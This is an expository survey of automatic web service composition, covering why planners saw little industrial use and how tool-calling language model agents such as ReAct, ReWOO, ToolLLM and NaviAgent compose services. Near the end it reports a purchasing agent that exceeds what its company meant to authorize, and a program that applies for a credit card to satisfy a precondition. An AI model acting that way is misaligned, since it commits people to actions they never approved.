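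The tool-calling loop is weakest at undoing earlier steps. The model's input includes a record of completed calls, but nothing in the loop makes the model act on it. If the card payment fails, the model may cancel the hotel but leave the flight booked, or report the failure and stop. If the application crashes after booking the flight, the loop ends and the model can't cancel anything. MCP offers limited help, because a tool definition has no field that links `book_flight` to `cancel_flight` or states that a ticket is non-refundable. The model has to infer this from the tools' names and descriptions.

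A developer can move these duties out of the model. Before each world-altering call, the application writes the call and its compensation to a log on disk. If the task fails, ordinary code runs the compensations in reverse order, even after a restart. The application should also create the request numbers for retries, because the model may generate a new number for the second attempt, and the hotel will then treat the retry as a new booking. The model can still decide whether to try another hotel before giving up on the trip, because that depends on what the customer wants.

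## What held back automatic composition before language models

By 2010 researchers had methods for finding, ordering and repairing compositions, and some of these methods searched thousands of services in seconds, but companies made little use of them. The evidence for this is mostly testimony from people in the field. In *Survey on Service Composition*, Kuropka and Meyer (2005) judged the tools immature and expected that much more research would be needed before anyone could use them conveniently. Businesses already ran hand-written workflows, but mainly for predictable work such as insurance claims. Weber, a researcher at the software company SAP, also reported in *Requirements for Implementing Business Process Models through Composition of Semantic Web Services* that automatic composition had not caught on widely. In 2014 Sheng and colleagues still considered full automation very difficult.

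These accounts agree, and the best-documented industrial project ended as a prototype, although researchers have a reason to say that more research is needed, and a company that composed services privately might never report it.

### Unstated goals

A planner needs a goal it can check, such as "flight booked and hotel booked". In *Web Service Composition*, Srivastava and Koehler (2003) of IBM found that companies usually hadn't stated their goals in this form. A company's process model describes the steps its documents go through and leaves the purpose implicit. In their example, a travel agency's explicit goal is to organize the trip perfectly, which a planner can't test. Its implicit goal is to create the right travel documents in a database. A planner could work towards that goal only after someone had identified it and written it down.

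Srivastava and Koehler don't report how many companies or processes they examined, so this is an informed observation, not a measurement. They also thought the planners of the time were unsuited to the job, partly because those planners struggled with loops, branches and newly created objects. Later planners made progress on these problems, but companies still didn't adopt them widely, so weak planners can't be the whole explanation.

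### Too few formal descriptions

Very few providers published the formal descriptions that most planning methods need. In *Deployed Semantic Services for the Common User of the Web*, Klusch and Zhing searched from January 2007 to February 2008 for descriptions written in OWL-S, WSDL-S, SAWSDL and the language used with WSMO. Their program queried search engines, scanned research papers for links and ran its own crawler, which explored 11.2 million links. It found 1,439 descriptions, but all but 65 came from collections that researchers had built for testing.

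If fewer than 5% of these 65 declared preconditions or effects, as in the finding mentioned earlier, then at most three did. Klusch and Zhing also didn't require a description to lead to a working service, so the number a program could actually have called may have been lower still.

The search couldn't cover services inside companies, and some research groups reported keeping their descriptions in private repositories. SAWSDL had also become a standard only in August 2007. The count therefore doesn't show much about composition within a single firm, but it is strong evidence that planners had almost nothing to work with on the open Web.

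Providers had little incentive to change this. Annotating a service would benefit a provider only if customers used composition programs, and those programs would be useful only if many providers had annotated their services. This explanation is plausible, but the count doesn't test it.

*A Gap Between Automated Service Composition Research and Software Engineering Development Practice* (Syu and Wang, 2023) describes the mismatch from the developer's side. It cites an earlier survey, which found that most composition research assumes services are described as tuples, structured lists of inputs, outputs and sometimes preconditions, effects and quality. Engineers, however, describe services in prose. For example, a person might write that a service "takes as input a patient ID to return the patient's description", while a composition program needs I = (patient ID) and O = (patient's description).

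They report several attempts to convert one into the other automatically, using about 160 problem statements from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and ten requests from composition papers. Hand-written extraction rules worked acceptably but took dozens of hours, perhaps a few hundred, to develop. A neural network learned the training examples almost perfectly but did poorly on new ones, probably because there were so few examples to train on.

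A bigger problem was that most of the collected descriptions didn't state the service's inputs and outputs. An engineer who reads "This service provides a hotel searching functionality" can guess that the service needs a location and returns a list of hotels, but an extraction program can only find inputs and outputs that are stated in the text.

Syu and Wang's paper is a problem statement and research plan, with no survey of why companies avoided automatic composition. It supports the claim that research and practice used different descriptions, but not the claim that this difference caused the low uptake.

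### A test case at SAP

SAP was a rare case in which the formal descriptions already existed. Hoffmann, Weber and Kraft (*SAP Speaks PDDL*, 2014) wanted business staff to create new processes by stating the result they needed. They considered the cost of the planning model the most critical obstacle, since a manager would need very good reasons to pay for one.

But SAP had already built a suitable model to help it develop software. The model covered 404 kinds of business object, such as customer quotes and invoices, and 2,418 transactions that affect them. Building it had taken several years, special modelling software and staff training. The researchers could translate it into a form of PDDL with no extra modelling.

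An example in their slides, *Planning@SAP*, concerns a quote that SAP's customer sends to a buyer. In simplified form, the model contains these actions:

| Action | What must hold first | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Check completeness | Nothing further | Complete, or not complete |
| Check consistency | Nothing further | Consistent, or not consistent |
| Check approval status | Complete and consistent | Approval needed, or not needed |
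| Approve | Approval needed | Approval granted |
| Submit | Approval granted or not needed | Submitted |
| Mark as accepted | Submitted | Accepted |
| Create sales order | Accepted | Sales order created |

Every action also requires that the quote is not archived. If the user chooses "sales order created" as the goal, the planner runs the two checks, looks up the approval status and adds the approval step on the branch that needs it. Both branches then submit the quote, mark it as accepted and create the order.

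An ordinary planner for uncertain results would reject this plan because the first check may find the quote incomplete, and no action in the table repairs an incomplete quote. The SAP planner allows a branch to end in failure if the goal cannot be reached from there, as long as at least one result of the check leads to the goal. It also uses each check at most once on a branch, since repeating a completeness check on an unchanged quote is pointless.

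Speed was rarely a problem. In one run with 2,616 actions, the planner took 1.76 seconds, including 0.01 seconds for the search. But the planning model left out many dependencies between business objects, so a more realistic version might be slower.

The prototype avoided several other obstacles because users picked goals from menus of status values, SAP owned all the services, and a person could inspect the process before it ran. Yet in 2009 the team had taken only the first steps towards a trial with a customer, and by 2014 the planner was still not part of an SAP product. Companies drop research prototypes for many reasons, including budgets and changes of strategy, but the case suggests that free descriptions were not enough to make composition a product. It also supports the claim about cost, because SAP needed years to build the model and did so for a different purpose.

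### Public services and registries

Another common explanation is that the Web had too few services worth combining. The available counts don't settle this:

| Source of the count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Public UDDI registry, at its closure in 2006 | Registry entries | Over 50,000 |
| Klusch and Zhing's search, 2007 | WSDL descriptions found on the Web | 600 |
| seekda, cited by Sheng and colleagues in 2014 | Web services | 28,606 |
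| ProgrammableWeb, cited by Syu and Wang in 2023 | Web services and APIs | Over 15,000 |

These numbers can't show a trend, because the sources counted different things in different ways. They also don't measure how many services could use one another's output. If ten thousand services each turned a company's name into a share price, the catalogue would be large, but no service in it could use another's output. A useful survey would count the pairs in which one service's output suits another's input. Without that count, a shortage of combinable services is plausible but not established.

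The largest number, the count of entries in the UDDI public registry, is also the least reliable. Microsoft's *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), a post on a developer's blog, explains that anyone could publish an entry and that, because the registry had no direct funding, nobody checked quality or removed dead entries. The post compares the result to a tragedy of the commons.

The companies that ran the registry explained its closure more favorably, saying that the registry had been a successful test of the standard, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort*. In a reply preserved in OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition* (2005), a recipient of the announcement objected that a global directory had been one of UDDI's goals and that the registry's third version had never left beta testing.

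The closure of the public UDDI registry probably did little harm to automatic composition. UDDI couldn't be searched by a service's inputs and outputs, companies continued to run internal registries, and other directories later listed thousands of services. It seems more likely that low demand for a public registry led to the closure than that the closure reduced demand.

### The move from WSDL to REST

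Many RESTful services had no WSDL file, only a Web page for programmers to read, so a composition program had no signature to match. That must have made those services harder to chain.

The move from WSDL to REST was at most a contributing cause. Kuropka and Meyer called composition tools immature in 2005, when WSDL was still the usual format. Planners also lost no preconditions or effects in the move, since WSDL had never included them. OpenAPI later restored machine-readable signatures for many services, but automatic composition still didn't become widespread. Sheng and colleagues' survey compares the two styles but gives no usage shares from which to estimate the move's effect.

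### Letting a program commit the company

Weber ruled out run-time composition for business use in the near future. In run-time composition, a program assembles and runs a process without review, and the results weren't reliable enough for processes that had to comply with financial regulations. He preferred composition at design time, so that a person could check the process and overrule the program before the process ran.

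One risk he cites is that a program that needs a credit card to complete a purchase might meet the precondition by applying for one. The plan is formally correct, but few customers would want it. Weber's list of 14 requirements shows how many rules a company would have to state to prevent unwanted plans. For example, two people may have to approve an insurance claim, and a customer who has complained about an invoice shouldn't get a payment reminder before the company has answered.

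Others doubted that companies would let programs choose their business partners. Jason Bloomberg, an analyst at the firm ZapThink, told Computerwoche that UDDI's original vision had failed because establishing a business relationship always involves people. In *The Myth of Open Web Services*, Petrie and Bussler (2008) argued that problems of trust, reliability and incompatible data made a free market of combinable services unlikely. They instead expected "service parks", where an owner vouches for the services and makes their data easier to combine.

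These are experts' opinions, without a survey of companies or a record of purchases that went wrong to support them. Distrust is a convincing reason not to run unreviewed compositions that spend money, but it explains much less about design-time tools such as SAP's, whose output a person could approve.

Weber also mentions a simpler possibility, that few customers need a program that composes services from scratch. Researchers often imagined a customer whose program books a flight and a hotel, but a travel agency is more likely to build that composition once, test it and offer it to everyone. If most requests are common enough for companies to serve this way, that would explain low demand even if every technical problem had a solution. This explanation also lacks direct evidence.

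### Scientific workflows

Planners had more success in science. Around 2002, researchers at the University of Southern California applied planning to *grids*, networks of computers that research institutions share. *The Role of Planning in Grid Computing* (Blythe, Deelman and colleagues, 2003) describes a system in which a scientist specifies the data they want and the planner builds a workflow of programs to produce it, comparing several complete plans to find a good one.

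The planner became part of Pegasus, a system for running scientific workflows. Its main test was the search for pulsars, rapidly spinning remnants of stars, in data from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. Deelman, Blythe and colleagues (2004) report in *Pegasus and the Pulsar Search* that a demonstration at a 2002 conference ran about 200 searches. One set of gravitational-physics runs described in *Mapping Abstract Complex Workflows onto Grid Environments* (2003) involved 975 tasks and 1,365 data transfers, which would be tedious to arrange by hand.

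Pegasus could also start from a workflow that already listed the steps, and then only find the data and computers to run them, as Deelman, Blythe and colleagues explain in *Pegasus*. This is not composition in the sense used here, so the system's wider use in science is weaker evidence for planning than the pulsar searches are. The planner was also incomplete. In *Planning for Workflow Construction and Maintenance on the Grid*, Blythe, Deelman and Gil (2003) wanted it to consult outside sources about resource limits and policies, and to monitor workflows and replan when conditions changed.

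Stream processing, in which programs continuously filter and combine incoming data, has some of the same advantages for a planner. The components mostly transform data, and users can make a request by naming the result they want.

The differences between the open Web, SAP and Pegasus help to separate the explanations:

| | Open Web | SAP prototype | Pegasus with its planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Usually implicit | Status values picked from a menu | Data that a scientist asks for |
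| Components | Many unrelated providers | One company's transactions | Specialized scientific programs |
| Formal descriptions | 65 found outside test collections | Existing model, years in the making | Available for the chosen application |
| Likely cost of a bad plan | An unwanted purchase | A reviewer's time | Wasted computing time |
| Recorded use | Research prototypes | Prototype, no product by 2014 | About 200 searches in a demonstration |

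Pegasus had clear goals, described components and mistakes that did little harm, so its success can't show which of these mattered most. The shortage of formal descriptions is the best-supported explanation, because Klusch and Zhing measured it and SAP's experience shows how much it took to fill the gap. The lack of explicit goals is the next best supported. The evidence for it is two researchers' observations, but both SAP and Pegasus worked in settings where users could name the result they wanted. SAP's prototype had the goals and the descriptions and still didn't become a product. Weak demand, distrust or company politics may explain why, but the published record doesn't show which.

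## How tool-calling language models compose services

A language model can compose services from a request and tool descriptions in ordinary prose, without the formal goal and formal descriptions that planners needed but could rarely get on the open Web. The methods differ mainly in how much of the composition the model writes before the first service runs, from a single call to a complete program. Most date from 2022 to 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, so the early performance figures are out of date, but the designs still help explain current agents.

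### One call at a time

*ReAct* (2022) combined tool calls with written reasoning. At each turn the model can write a thought, which changes nothing outside the conversation, or an action, which calls a tool. For the Lisbon weather request, the model might write that `forecast` needs coordinates, then call `lookup_city`. If each call has its own turn, the request takes four turns, three for the calls and one for the answer.

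After the first call, the model can choose each call based on the results so far. If `lookup_city` returns both Lisbon, Portugal, and Lisbon, Ohio, the model can ask the user which one they mean. The application can check each call against the tool's input schema, but nothing checks whether the calls are leading towards an answer.

This loop is still common. According to *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), applications that use MCP run it until the model judges the request satisfied. A planner, in contrast, stops only when its simulated state contains every fact in the goal. MCP standardizes how an application connects to tools, but the application handles the planning.

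The written thoughts may matter less than *ReAct* suggested. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts on tasks such as AlfWorld, a simulated household. It found that success depended mostly on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and that even replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance. This criticism applies more to the prompts than to the loop. Current models learn to call tools during training and usually need no worked examples.

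The loop also leaves a poor record of which steps depended on which. If `resolve_date` returned the wrong Friday, the agent has to repeat `forecast` but not `lookup_city`. A log lists the calls in order but doesn't show which ones depended on `resolve_date`. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) reconstructed such dependencies from six collections of agent runs and used them to predict which runs would fail. Within a collection, the reconstructed links did not predict failure detectably better than links rewired at random with the same number per step. Reconstructing dependencies afterwards may therefore be a poor substitute for recording them as the agent works.

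The main drawback of using a language model is the time it takes. *Doing Less with More* (Garimella, Srivastava and Sheth, 2026) reports a test on 1,000 arithmetic expressions, most with a single operation, with four tools: addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Ordinary code that called the tools through MCP took 2.25 milliseconds per expression and was always right. REST took the same time and SOAP slightly longer. Granite4-3B, a small language model, took 1.13 seconds with the same tools, about 500 times as long, and got 96.5% to 98% of the answers right. Another small model, Phi4-mini, never called a tool.

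The tools ran on the same computer as the models, so the ratio would be smaller for slow remote services. The error rates are also weak evidence about large commercial models. But any agent that works one call at a time needs a model turn for every step, even a simple one.

### A plan before the first call

Planning all the tasks before running any of them reduces the number of turns. In *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT divides a request into tasks and chooses an AI model for each, using the descriptions in Hugging Face, an online library of models. The system then runs the models, and ChatGPT summarizes the results.

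*GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing a request into tasks before looking at the tools can produce tasks that no tool fits. For the Lisbon request, the model might write a single task, "get the weather in Lisbon", and choose `forecast` for it without having the coordinates that `forecast` needs.

ReWOO, which Binfeng Xu and colleagues published in 2023, has the model write all the calls at once, with placeholders for results that don't exist yet. In simplified notation, the Lisbon plan is:

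```
E1 = lookup_city("Lisbon")
E2 = resolve_date("Friday")
E3 = forecast(E1.latitude, E1.longitude, E2.date)
```

An ordinary program fills in the placeholders as results arrive and calls the model again only to write the answer. The Internet Softbot used placeholders for the same purpose. A person can inspect the plan before it runs, and a program could check that every placeholder refers to an earlier call. But the plan continues even when a result is unexpected. If E1 is Lisbon, Ohio, the user gets the wrong forecast unless the model detects the error at the end.

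LLMCompiler, from Sehoon Kim and colleagues in the same year, treats the placeholders as a dependency graph. E1 and E2 don't refer to other results, so both calls can start immediately, and E3 starts when both have finished. These are the same two rounds that forward chaining found for this request. LLMCompiler can also replan after the results come back.

The savings grow with the number of calls. Suppose a user asks whether Lisbon or Oslo will be warmer on Friday, which takes five calls, and that each model turn takes two seconds and each call one second:

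| Method | Model turns | Rounds of calls | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per turn | 6 | 5 | 17 s |
| Several calls per turn | 3 | 2 | 8 s |
| Full plan, calls one after another | 2 | 5 | 9 s |
| Full plan, independent calls together | 2 | 2 | 6 s |

The real difference would be smaller, because writing a whole plan takes longer than writing one call. An agent that can make several calls per turn gets most of the benefit and still receives the coordinates before requesting the forecasts.

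### Searching through possible calls

A single plan or run can reach a dead end. ToolLLM, a 2023 system from Yujia Qin and colleagues, lets the model go back to an earlier step and try a different call. The calls form a tree, which the model explores one branch at a time. As in the basic loop, the model chooses only the next call in advance. It also judges whether a branch has failed.

To answer the question about a late flight to Lisbon, the model might call `lookup_city` and `find_airport`, find no use for the airport code, and backtrack. It might then call `flight_status` with an invented flight number. Forward chaining got stuck at the same point without running any service, and could identify the flight number as the missing input.

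Exploring a branch means running its calls, so this kind of search suits services that only return data. If two branches each book a hotel room, the user ends up with two rooms. McIlraith and Son's Golog interpreter avoided this by simulating every booking until it had a complete plan. A tool-calling agent can't easily do the same, because it has no formal statement of what each booking would change.

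The evidence that backtracking helps is mixed. *NaviAgent* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared ToolLLM's method with ReAct on three models, and ToolLLM's method clearly raised the overall success rate on only one.

### Tool graphs

Another way to avoid dead ends is to give the model a graph of which tools work together. In Liu, Peng and colleagues' *ToolNet* (2024), each tool is a node, and weighted links lead to the tools that may come next. The links are fixed before the first call. The model starts at one tool and repeatedly chooses among its successors. After `lookup_city`, for example, it might choose between only `forecast` and `find_airport`, and listing these takes far less text than listing the full catalogue.

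A graph of this kind can omit a tool that the request needs. `lookup_city` supplies nothing to `resolve_date`, so a graph of data dependencies has no link between them. A model that follows only these links would reach `forecast` without a date. Elmaghraoui and colleagues' precomputed paths had the same weakness.

Jiang and colleagues' NaviAgent uses a graph with separate nodes for tools and for their inputs and outputs. It first merges parameters that have different names but the same meaning. In one example, the `name` input of a location service and the `city` input of a hospital service both become `city_name`, while the hospital service's own `name` input becomes `hospital_name`. An ontology would specify what each parameter means, whereas NaviAgent groups parameters by the similarity of their descriptions.

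The system then searches backward from a target tool. Starting from `forecast`, it would identify the inputs latitude, longitude and date, then find the tools that supply them, `lookup_city` and `resolve_date`. A similarity search tends to miss the second of these, the date converter. The graph resembles the service match graph described earlier, but its links are partly statistical. If `lookup_city` preceded 80 of the 100 recorded uses of `forecast`, the link between them would start with a weight of 0.8. A neural network estimates links missing from the records. The search discards weak links, so it may fail even when a composition exists.

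At each step, the model chooses whether to answer directly, ask the user for clarification, retrieve a chain of tools or run one. Because it can retrieve a chain, it doesn't have to plan one itself. If a tool fails, the system looks first for a replacement with matching inputs and outputs, then for another source of the data, and finally for a different chain.

On 303 requests to 50 live services, NaviAgent succeeded 64.6% of the time with the DeepSeek-V3 model, against 52.6% for ToolNet and 34.1% for ReAct. It averaged 36 seconds per request, while ReAct took 23. Part of the gain comes from the graph. In a separate test on simulated services, adding it to ReAct raised the success rate from 34.5% to 45.7%. Besides taking more time, NaviAgent also requires someone to build the graph and keep it current.

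Gao and colleagues train a model to learn a graph of which tools can follow which. Each tool has its own token, and the model can produce only the tokens of real tools, so it can't invent one. It writes the whole sequence before any tool runs, so it gets no feedback from execution. Changing the tool catalogue could also require more training.

Gao and colleagues' tests also show that a sequence can contain only valid links and still be wrong. A rival system, GNN4Plan, used only links in the graph, yet it produced the expected sequence for only 6% to 38% of requests. Their own system managed 39% to 75%. These scores somewhat understate performance, because a sequence that swaps two independent calls counts as wrong. Still, most of GNN4Plan's errors resemble those of forward chaining over vague types, where every connection is allowed but the result doesn't answer the question.

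The tests also used only requests whose tools form a chain. The correct Lisbon plan is illegal if a link means that one tool supplies input to another, because `resolve_date` uses nothing from `lookup_city`. If a link means only that one tool may follow another, a legal plan may still lack an input.

A language model can also help build a graph. *EnvFactory* (2026) uses a model to add missing links wherever one tool's output could reasonably feed another, even if the parameter names differ. The prompt also has the model judge whether a sensible user would run the tools in that order. These links need no ontology, but they rest on a model's inference about the tools, whereas a match between declared concepts at least rests on a provider's commitment.

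### Code that calls tools

The model can also write a program that makes the calls. Suppose a user wants to know which of 50 capitals will have rain on Friday:

```python
friday = resolve_date("Friday")
wet = []
for city in capitals:
    place = lookup_city(city)
    weather = forecast(place.latitude, place.longitude, friday)
    if "rain" in weather:
        wet.append(city)
print(wet)
```

The program makes 101 calls, but the model needs only two turns, one to write the code and one to present the list. An agent that made one call per turn would need 102 turns. If each result took 200 tokens and stayed in the model's input, the agent would process about a million tokens of results in total, because each turn would include all the earlier results again. The program keeps the intermediate data out of the model's input.

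That saving has drawbacks. If `forecast` describes the weather in one city as "showers", the program leaves that city out, whereas a model reading the results would probably include it. A loop can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices, which matters more if the program sends messages or makes payments. The application therefore needs a restricted environment for running the code and a way to pause calls with outside effects until they are approved.

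The interpreter detects syntax errors and some failed calls, but it can't check whether the program answers the question. SyPet required at least one test with a known answer for this reason, and APIphany simulated its candidate programs on recorded responses. A model can write tests too, but if it misinterprets the request, the program and the test may contain the same mistake.

Another advantage of code is that developers can inspect it and run it again. *Adopting Large Language Models to Automated System Integration* treats this as the main difference between composition, which produces something reusable, and tool-calling agents, which call tools as they work out an answer. A program for the rain question could run every Thursday without a model. Developers can also put such programs in an agent's skill files so the agent doesn't have to rewrite them.

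### Compared with classical composition

Each method has a close relative in the earlier research, but none matches it completely.

| Method | Fixed before the first call | Closest earlier method | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call at a time (ReAct) | The first call | The Internet Softbot, which gathered information as it planned | The softbot's actions had declared effects |
| Full plan (HuggingGPT, ReWOO) | All the tasks or calls | Classical planning | No test that the plan reaches the goal |
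| Dependency graph (LLMCompiler) | All the calls and their data flow | Forward chaining in rounds | The model writes the links, which may be wrong |
| Tree search (ToolLLM) | The first call | Golog's search over open choices | Every branch runs real calls |
| Tool graph (ToolNet, NaviAgent) | The possible links | The service match graph | Links are partly estimates |
| Trained graph (GRAFT) | The whole sequence of tools | Chaining by inputs and outputs | Legal links don't ensure that every input is available |
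| Code | A program with loops and branches | SyPet, or a generated BPEL process | No required test or proof |

The lack of declared effects explains several of these differences. A model may infer from general knowledge that low-battery mode could cut off cellular service, and so send the message first, but it can't infer an unusual effect that the description omits.

Without specified effects, nothing guarantees that a plan is valid either. A sound planner returns only plans that reach the goal according to the service descriptions. A language model can return a plan that uses the wrong tool or leaves out a step, and it may give different plans for the same request. If it fails to find a plan, one may still exist.

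When users state goals in plain language, requests are easier to make but results are harder to check. "Sort out my trip to Lisbon" doesn't specify whether the user wants a hotel, what it may cost or whether a night train would do. A model can fill these gaps with sensible guesses or ask the user, whereas a planner needs an explicit goal.

A model's knowledge from training works like an extra set of undeclared services. Suppose the user asks for Friday's weather in the capital of Portugal. No service in the toy catalogue takes a country and returns a city, so forward chaining fails. A model can supply "Lisbon", and may also supply the coordinates and skip `lookup_city`. The same ability is dangerous when the missing item is something the model can only guess, such as a flight number.

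### Inheritance or rediscovery

These similarities don't establish that the designers of the new methods borrowed from the old ones. NaviAgent is the best test because it shares so much with composition research: links through shared parameters, backward search, and replacing a failed service with one that has the same inputs and outputs. It cites papers from 1975 and 1983 on general search methods, but none on service composition. GRAFT doesn't cite any work on service composition either.

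No influence is documented for these two systems, and independent rediscovery is the simplest explanation. Chaining outputs to inputs is an obvious idea for anyone with a large collection of functions, so two groups could easily arrive at it separately. However, citations are an imperfect record because researchers can pick up an idea from a textbook or a colleague without tracing its origin. Two reference lists are also not enough to determine where ReAct, HuggingGPT or ToolNet came from.

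Influence in the other direction is well documented, because composition researchers cite both traditions. *Adopting Large Language Models to Automated System Integration* cites ReAct alongside planners for Web services from 2002 and 2003. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites ReAct and McIlraith and Son's work with Golog. Some researchers have also worked in both traditions. Beheshti's co-authors include Benatallah, who worked with Zeng on choosing services by quality, and Sheng, who surveyed the field in 2014. Srivastava, who described companies' unstated goals with Koehler in 2003, worked with Garimella on the arithmetic comparison.

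Agents did inherit the services they call. Tool calling runs on the Web interfaces that REST made common, as Beheshti and colleagues note. A model that calls a weather service today may be using an address that programmers have called for years. Any similar inheritance is undocumented for the composition methods in NaviAgent and GRAFT.

### The response from service-composition researchers

Aiello and Georgievski's ChatGPT experiment of May 2023, described earlier, was among the first responses. They estimated that a developer would need a few hours to a day to write the same program. GPT-3.5's version passed on a city name instead of coordinates, added an access key that the weather service didn't require, called a nonexistent function for finding capitals, and read fields that were not in the replies. Yet Aiello and Georgievski thought such models might make service registries, BPEL and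 WSDL unnecessary.

That view was too optimistic about service descriptions. GPT-3.5 relied on what it had learned in training, whereas later systems supplied service descriptions with the request. MCP's tool definitions now give a model much of the information that WSDL gave a programmer's tools.

Pesl, Stötzner and colleagues (2023), in the replication data for *Uncovering LLMs for Service-Composition*, separated finding services from combining them. They collected composition scenarios from the research literature and asked ChatGPT to name real services for them. They then asked it to write Python programs, once with that list and once without. This design can show whether a program is bad because it uses the wrong services or because it connects them badly. According to *Adopting Large Language Models to Automated System Integration*, the early work suffered from imperfect results, invented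 details and limits on input length.

In a later, larger test, *Compositio Prompto* gave 14 models OpenAPI descriptions and eight tasks involving six parking services and two payment services (Pesl, Mombrey and colleagues, 2024, replication data). Each model had three attempts per task, and only the best counted. Several models, especially those with more than 70 billion parameters, solved some of the tasks, but none solved all eight. The failed solutions were often close enough to a hand-written one for a developer to repair. The models are now old, and eight tasks in one domain are too few to predict performance elsewhere.

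The nine studies that Georgievski and Aiello reviewed in 2025 covered some phases of composition far more often than others:

| Phase | Studies that covered it |
|---|---|
| Request specification | 8 |
| Discovery | 8 |
| Composition | 5 |
| Execution | 3 |
| Monitoring | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 |

Only the study of RestGPT, a 2023 system that alternates between composing, running and checking calls, covered everything. But the table leaves out ReAct, HuggingGPT and ToolLLM, although agents of this kind run calls and respond to errors. The table is therefore better evidence of what a small group of composition studies had examined than of what language models could do.

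On the automation scale described earlier, which Aiello proposed in 2022, Level 5 is full automation. In 2023 Aiello and Georgievski hoped that ChatGPT would help raise composition from Level 2 to Level 3, with tools that build systems under light supervision. Their later rating of about Level 2 doesn't cover tool-calling agents. An agent that finds another hotel when the first is full exceeds Level 2 in one respect, because it handles the failure without a person, but it falls short of Level 5.

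Beheshti and colleagues' scale, also numbered from zero, instead measures how much authority a person gives an agent. At the lowest level the agent only advises, and at the highest it takes high-consequence actions and needs certification and liability rules. An agent can rank differently on the two scales. For example, a company might have an agent that can arrange a whole trip but allow it only to recommend flights.

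To fully automate service composition, Georgievski and Aiello proposed pairing models that specialize in reasoning, which would interpret the request and plan, with models that specialize in acting, which would run the services and handle failures. They had not built a prototype. Current agents often use one model for both jobs, so the division matters less than it did, but those tasks still need to be done.

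### Which old obstacles remain

Language models have largely removed the need to write a formal goal before composition can begin. They have also removed the need for providers to annotate services with ontology concepts, because a model can choose a service from its prose description. These two requirements were the best-supported explanations for why automatic composition failed on the open Web.

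However, the information that formal descriptions contained is still missing. Beheshti and colleagues complain that agents advertise what they can do in unverified prose, without the binding contracts that services had. They also find that agent builders almost entirely neglect quality of service.

Weber suspected that few customers needed new compositions, but demand may have changed now that a model makes it practical to compose services for a request that only one person will ever make. Weber's argument still holds for common requests, and Garimella and colleagues' timings support it. If the steps are already known, ordinary code runs them faster and more reliably than a small model does.

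Trust remains the hardest problem for services that spend money. Beheshti and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that stays within its technical permissions but exceeds what the company meant to authorize, much like Weber's program that applied for a credit card to complete a purchase. Beheshti and colleagues propose an explicit contract for each delegated goal, enforced by software outside the model that can require approval, keep a log and withdraw permission. Their paper is a manifesto, written partly to argue that service-computing researchers should lead the field, and it reports no trial of such a system. The proposal also depends on someone stating the limits in advance, and a company that never recorded the purpose of its travel process may not have specified which purchases to forbid.

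## Combining a language model with a planner

A planner finds plans that reach the goal, but someone must first describe the goal and the actions formally. A language model can plan without a formal description, though its plan may fail. Researchers have combined the two in three ways, which differ in what the model writes. The model can translate the request into PDDL for a planner to solve, or propose a plan for another program to check. It can also supply only goals and arguments, while fixed rules turn the tool catalogue into planning actions.

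### Translating the request

PDDL splits a planning problem into a *domain file*, which describes the possible actions, and a *problem file*, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In *LLM+P* (2023), a person writes the domain file, a language model writes the problem file from a prose description, and a classical planner solves the problem. The language model then translates the plan into prose. In tests on robot tasks, this method found optimal plans for most problems, while the language models of the time mostly failed to write a workable plan by themselves.

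For the phone with low-battery mode, a person would describe the two tools once. When the user asks to text Ana and turn on low-battery mode, the model only has to write:

```
(:init (have_number) (have_text) (cellular_on))
(:goal (and (message_sent) (low_battery_mode)))
```

The planner then puts the message first. But if the model leaves `low_battery_mode` out of the goal, the planner returns a correct plan for a request the user didn't make.

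*GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues, 2025) describes an office assistant from the bank JPMorganChase that works in a similar way. The language model lists the objects, initial state and goals as JSON, which it writes more easily than PDDL and which can hold file paths and e-mail addresses. A fixed program converts the JSON to PDDL. Each planning action has one Python function that carries it out and another that checks whether it worked. The system plans again after a failure.

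In one of their examples, a user wants a chart and can get the data from either of two databases. Reading the first costs 1 and querying it costs 5. Reading the second costs 2 and querying it costs 2, so the planner chooses the second, for a total of 4 instead of 6. GPT-4o, asked to plan the same task by itself, did not find the lower-cost option. However, the user's request gives the cost of reading the second database as 3, not 2. The difference may be a misprint, and the second database has the lower total either way. A planner couldn't detect such a mismatch, because it receives only the problem file, not the request.

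### How often models write correct PDDL

Studies from 2026 show that strong models now write simple problem files reliably. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models a correct domain file and up to three attempts at each problem file. Their system accepted a file if its syntax was valid, a planner could solve it and a language model judged it faithful to the description. They then compared the files with reference versions. On about 60 problems from a test set called Planetarium, with no worked example in the prompt, the results were:

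| Model | Accepted by the system | Same meaning as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

Problems with durations or numerical quantities were harder to assess. The system accepted 98% of GPT-5.5's files, but only 7% matched the reference. A match required the same encoding, not just the same meaning, so some of the mismatched files were probably correct. Others had errors, such as leaving out the quantity to minimize. The model used to judge faithfulness agreed with human reviewers on only 13 of 24 files, so its judgments couldn't reliably show which files were correct. Most of the descriptions were also structured much like PDDL, unlike a user request such as "Sort out my trip to Lisbon."

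Writing the domain file is harder, because the model has to work out every precondition and effect. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), Liu, Kong and colleagues tested this on ten domains from planning competitions. A planner could solve 71% of the problems with domain files that GPT-5 mini wrote in one pass. Their method checks each action separately, tries the whole file on a sample problem and has the model revise it. This raised the figure to 93% for GPT-5 mini, and from 53% to 95% for DeepSeek-v4-flash.

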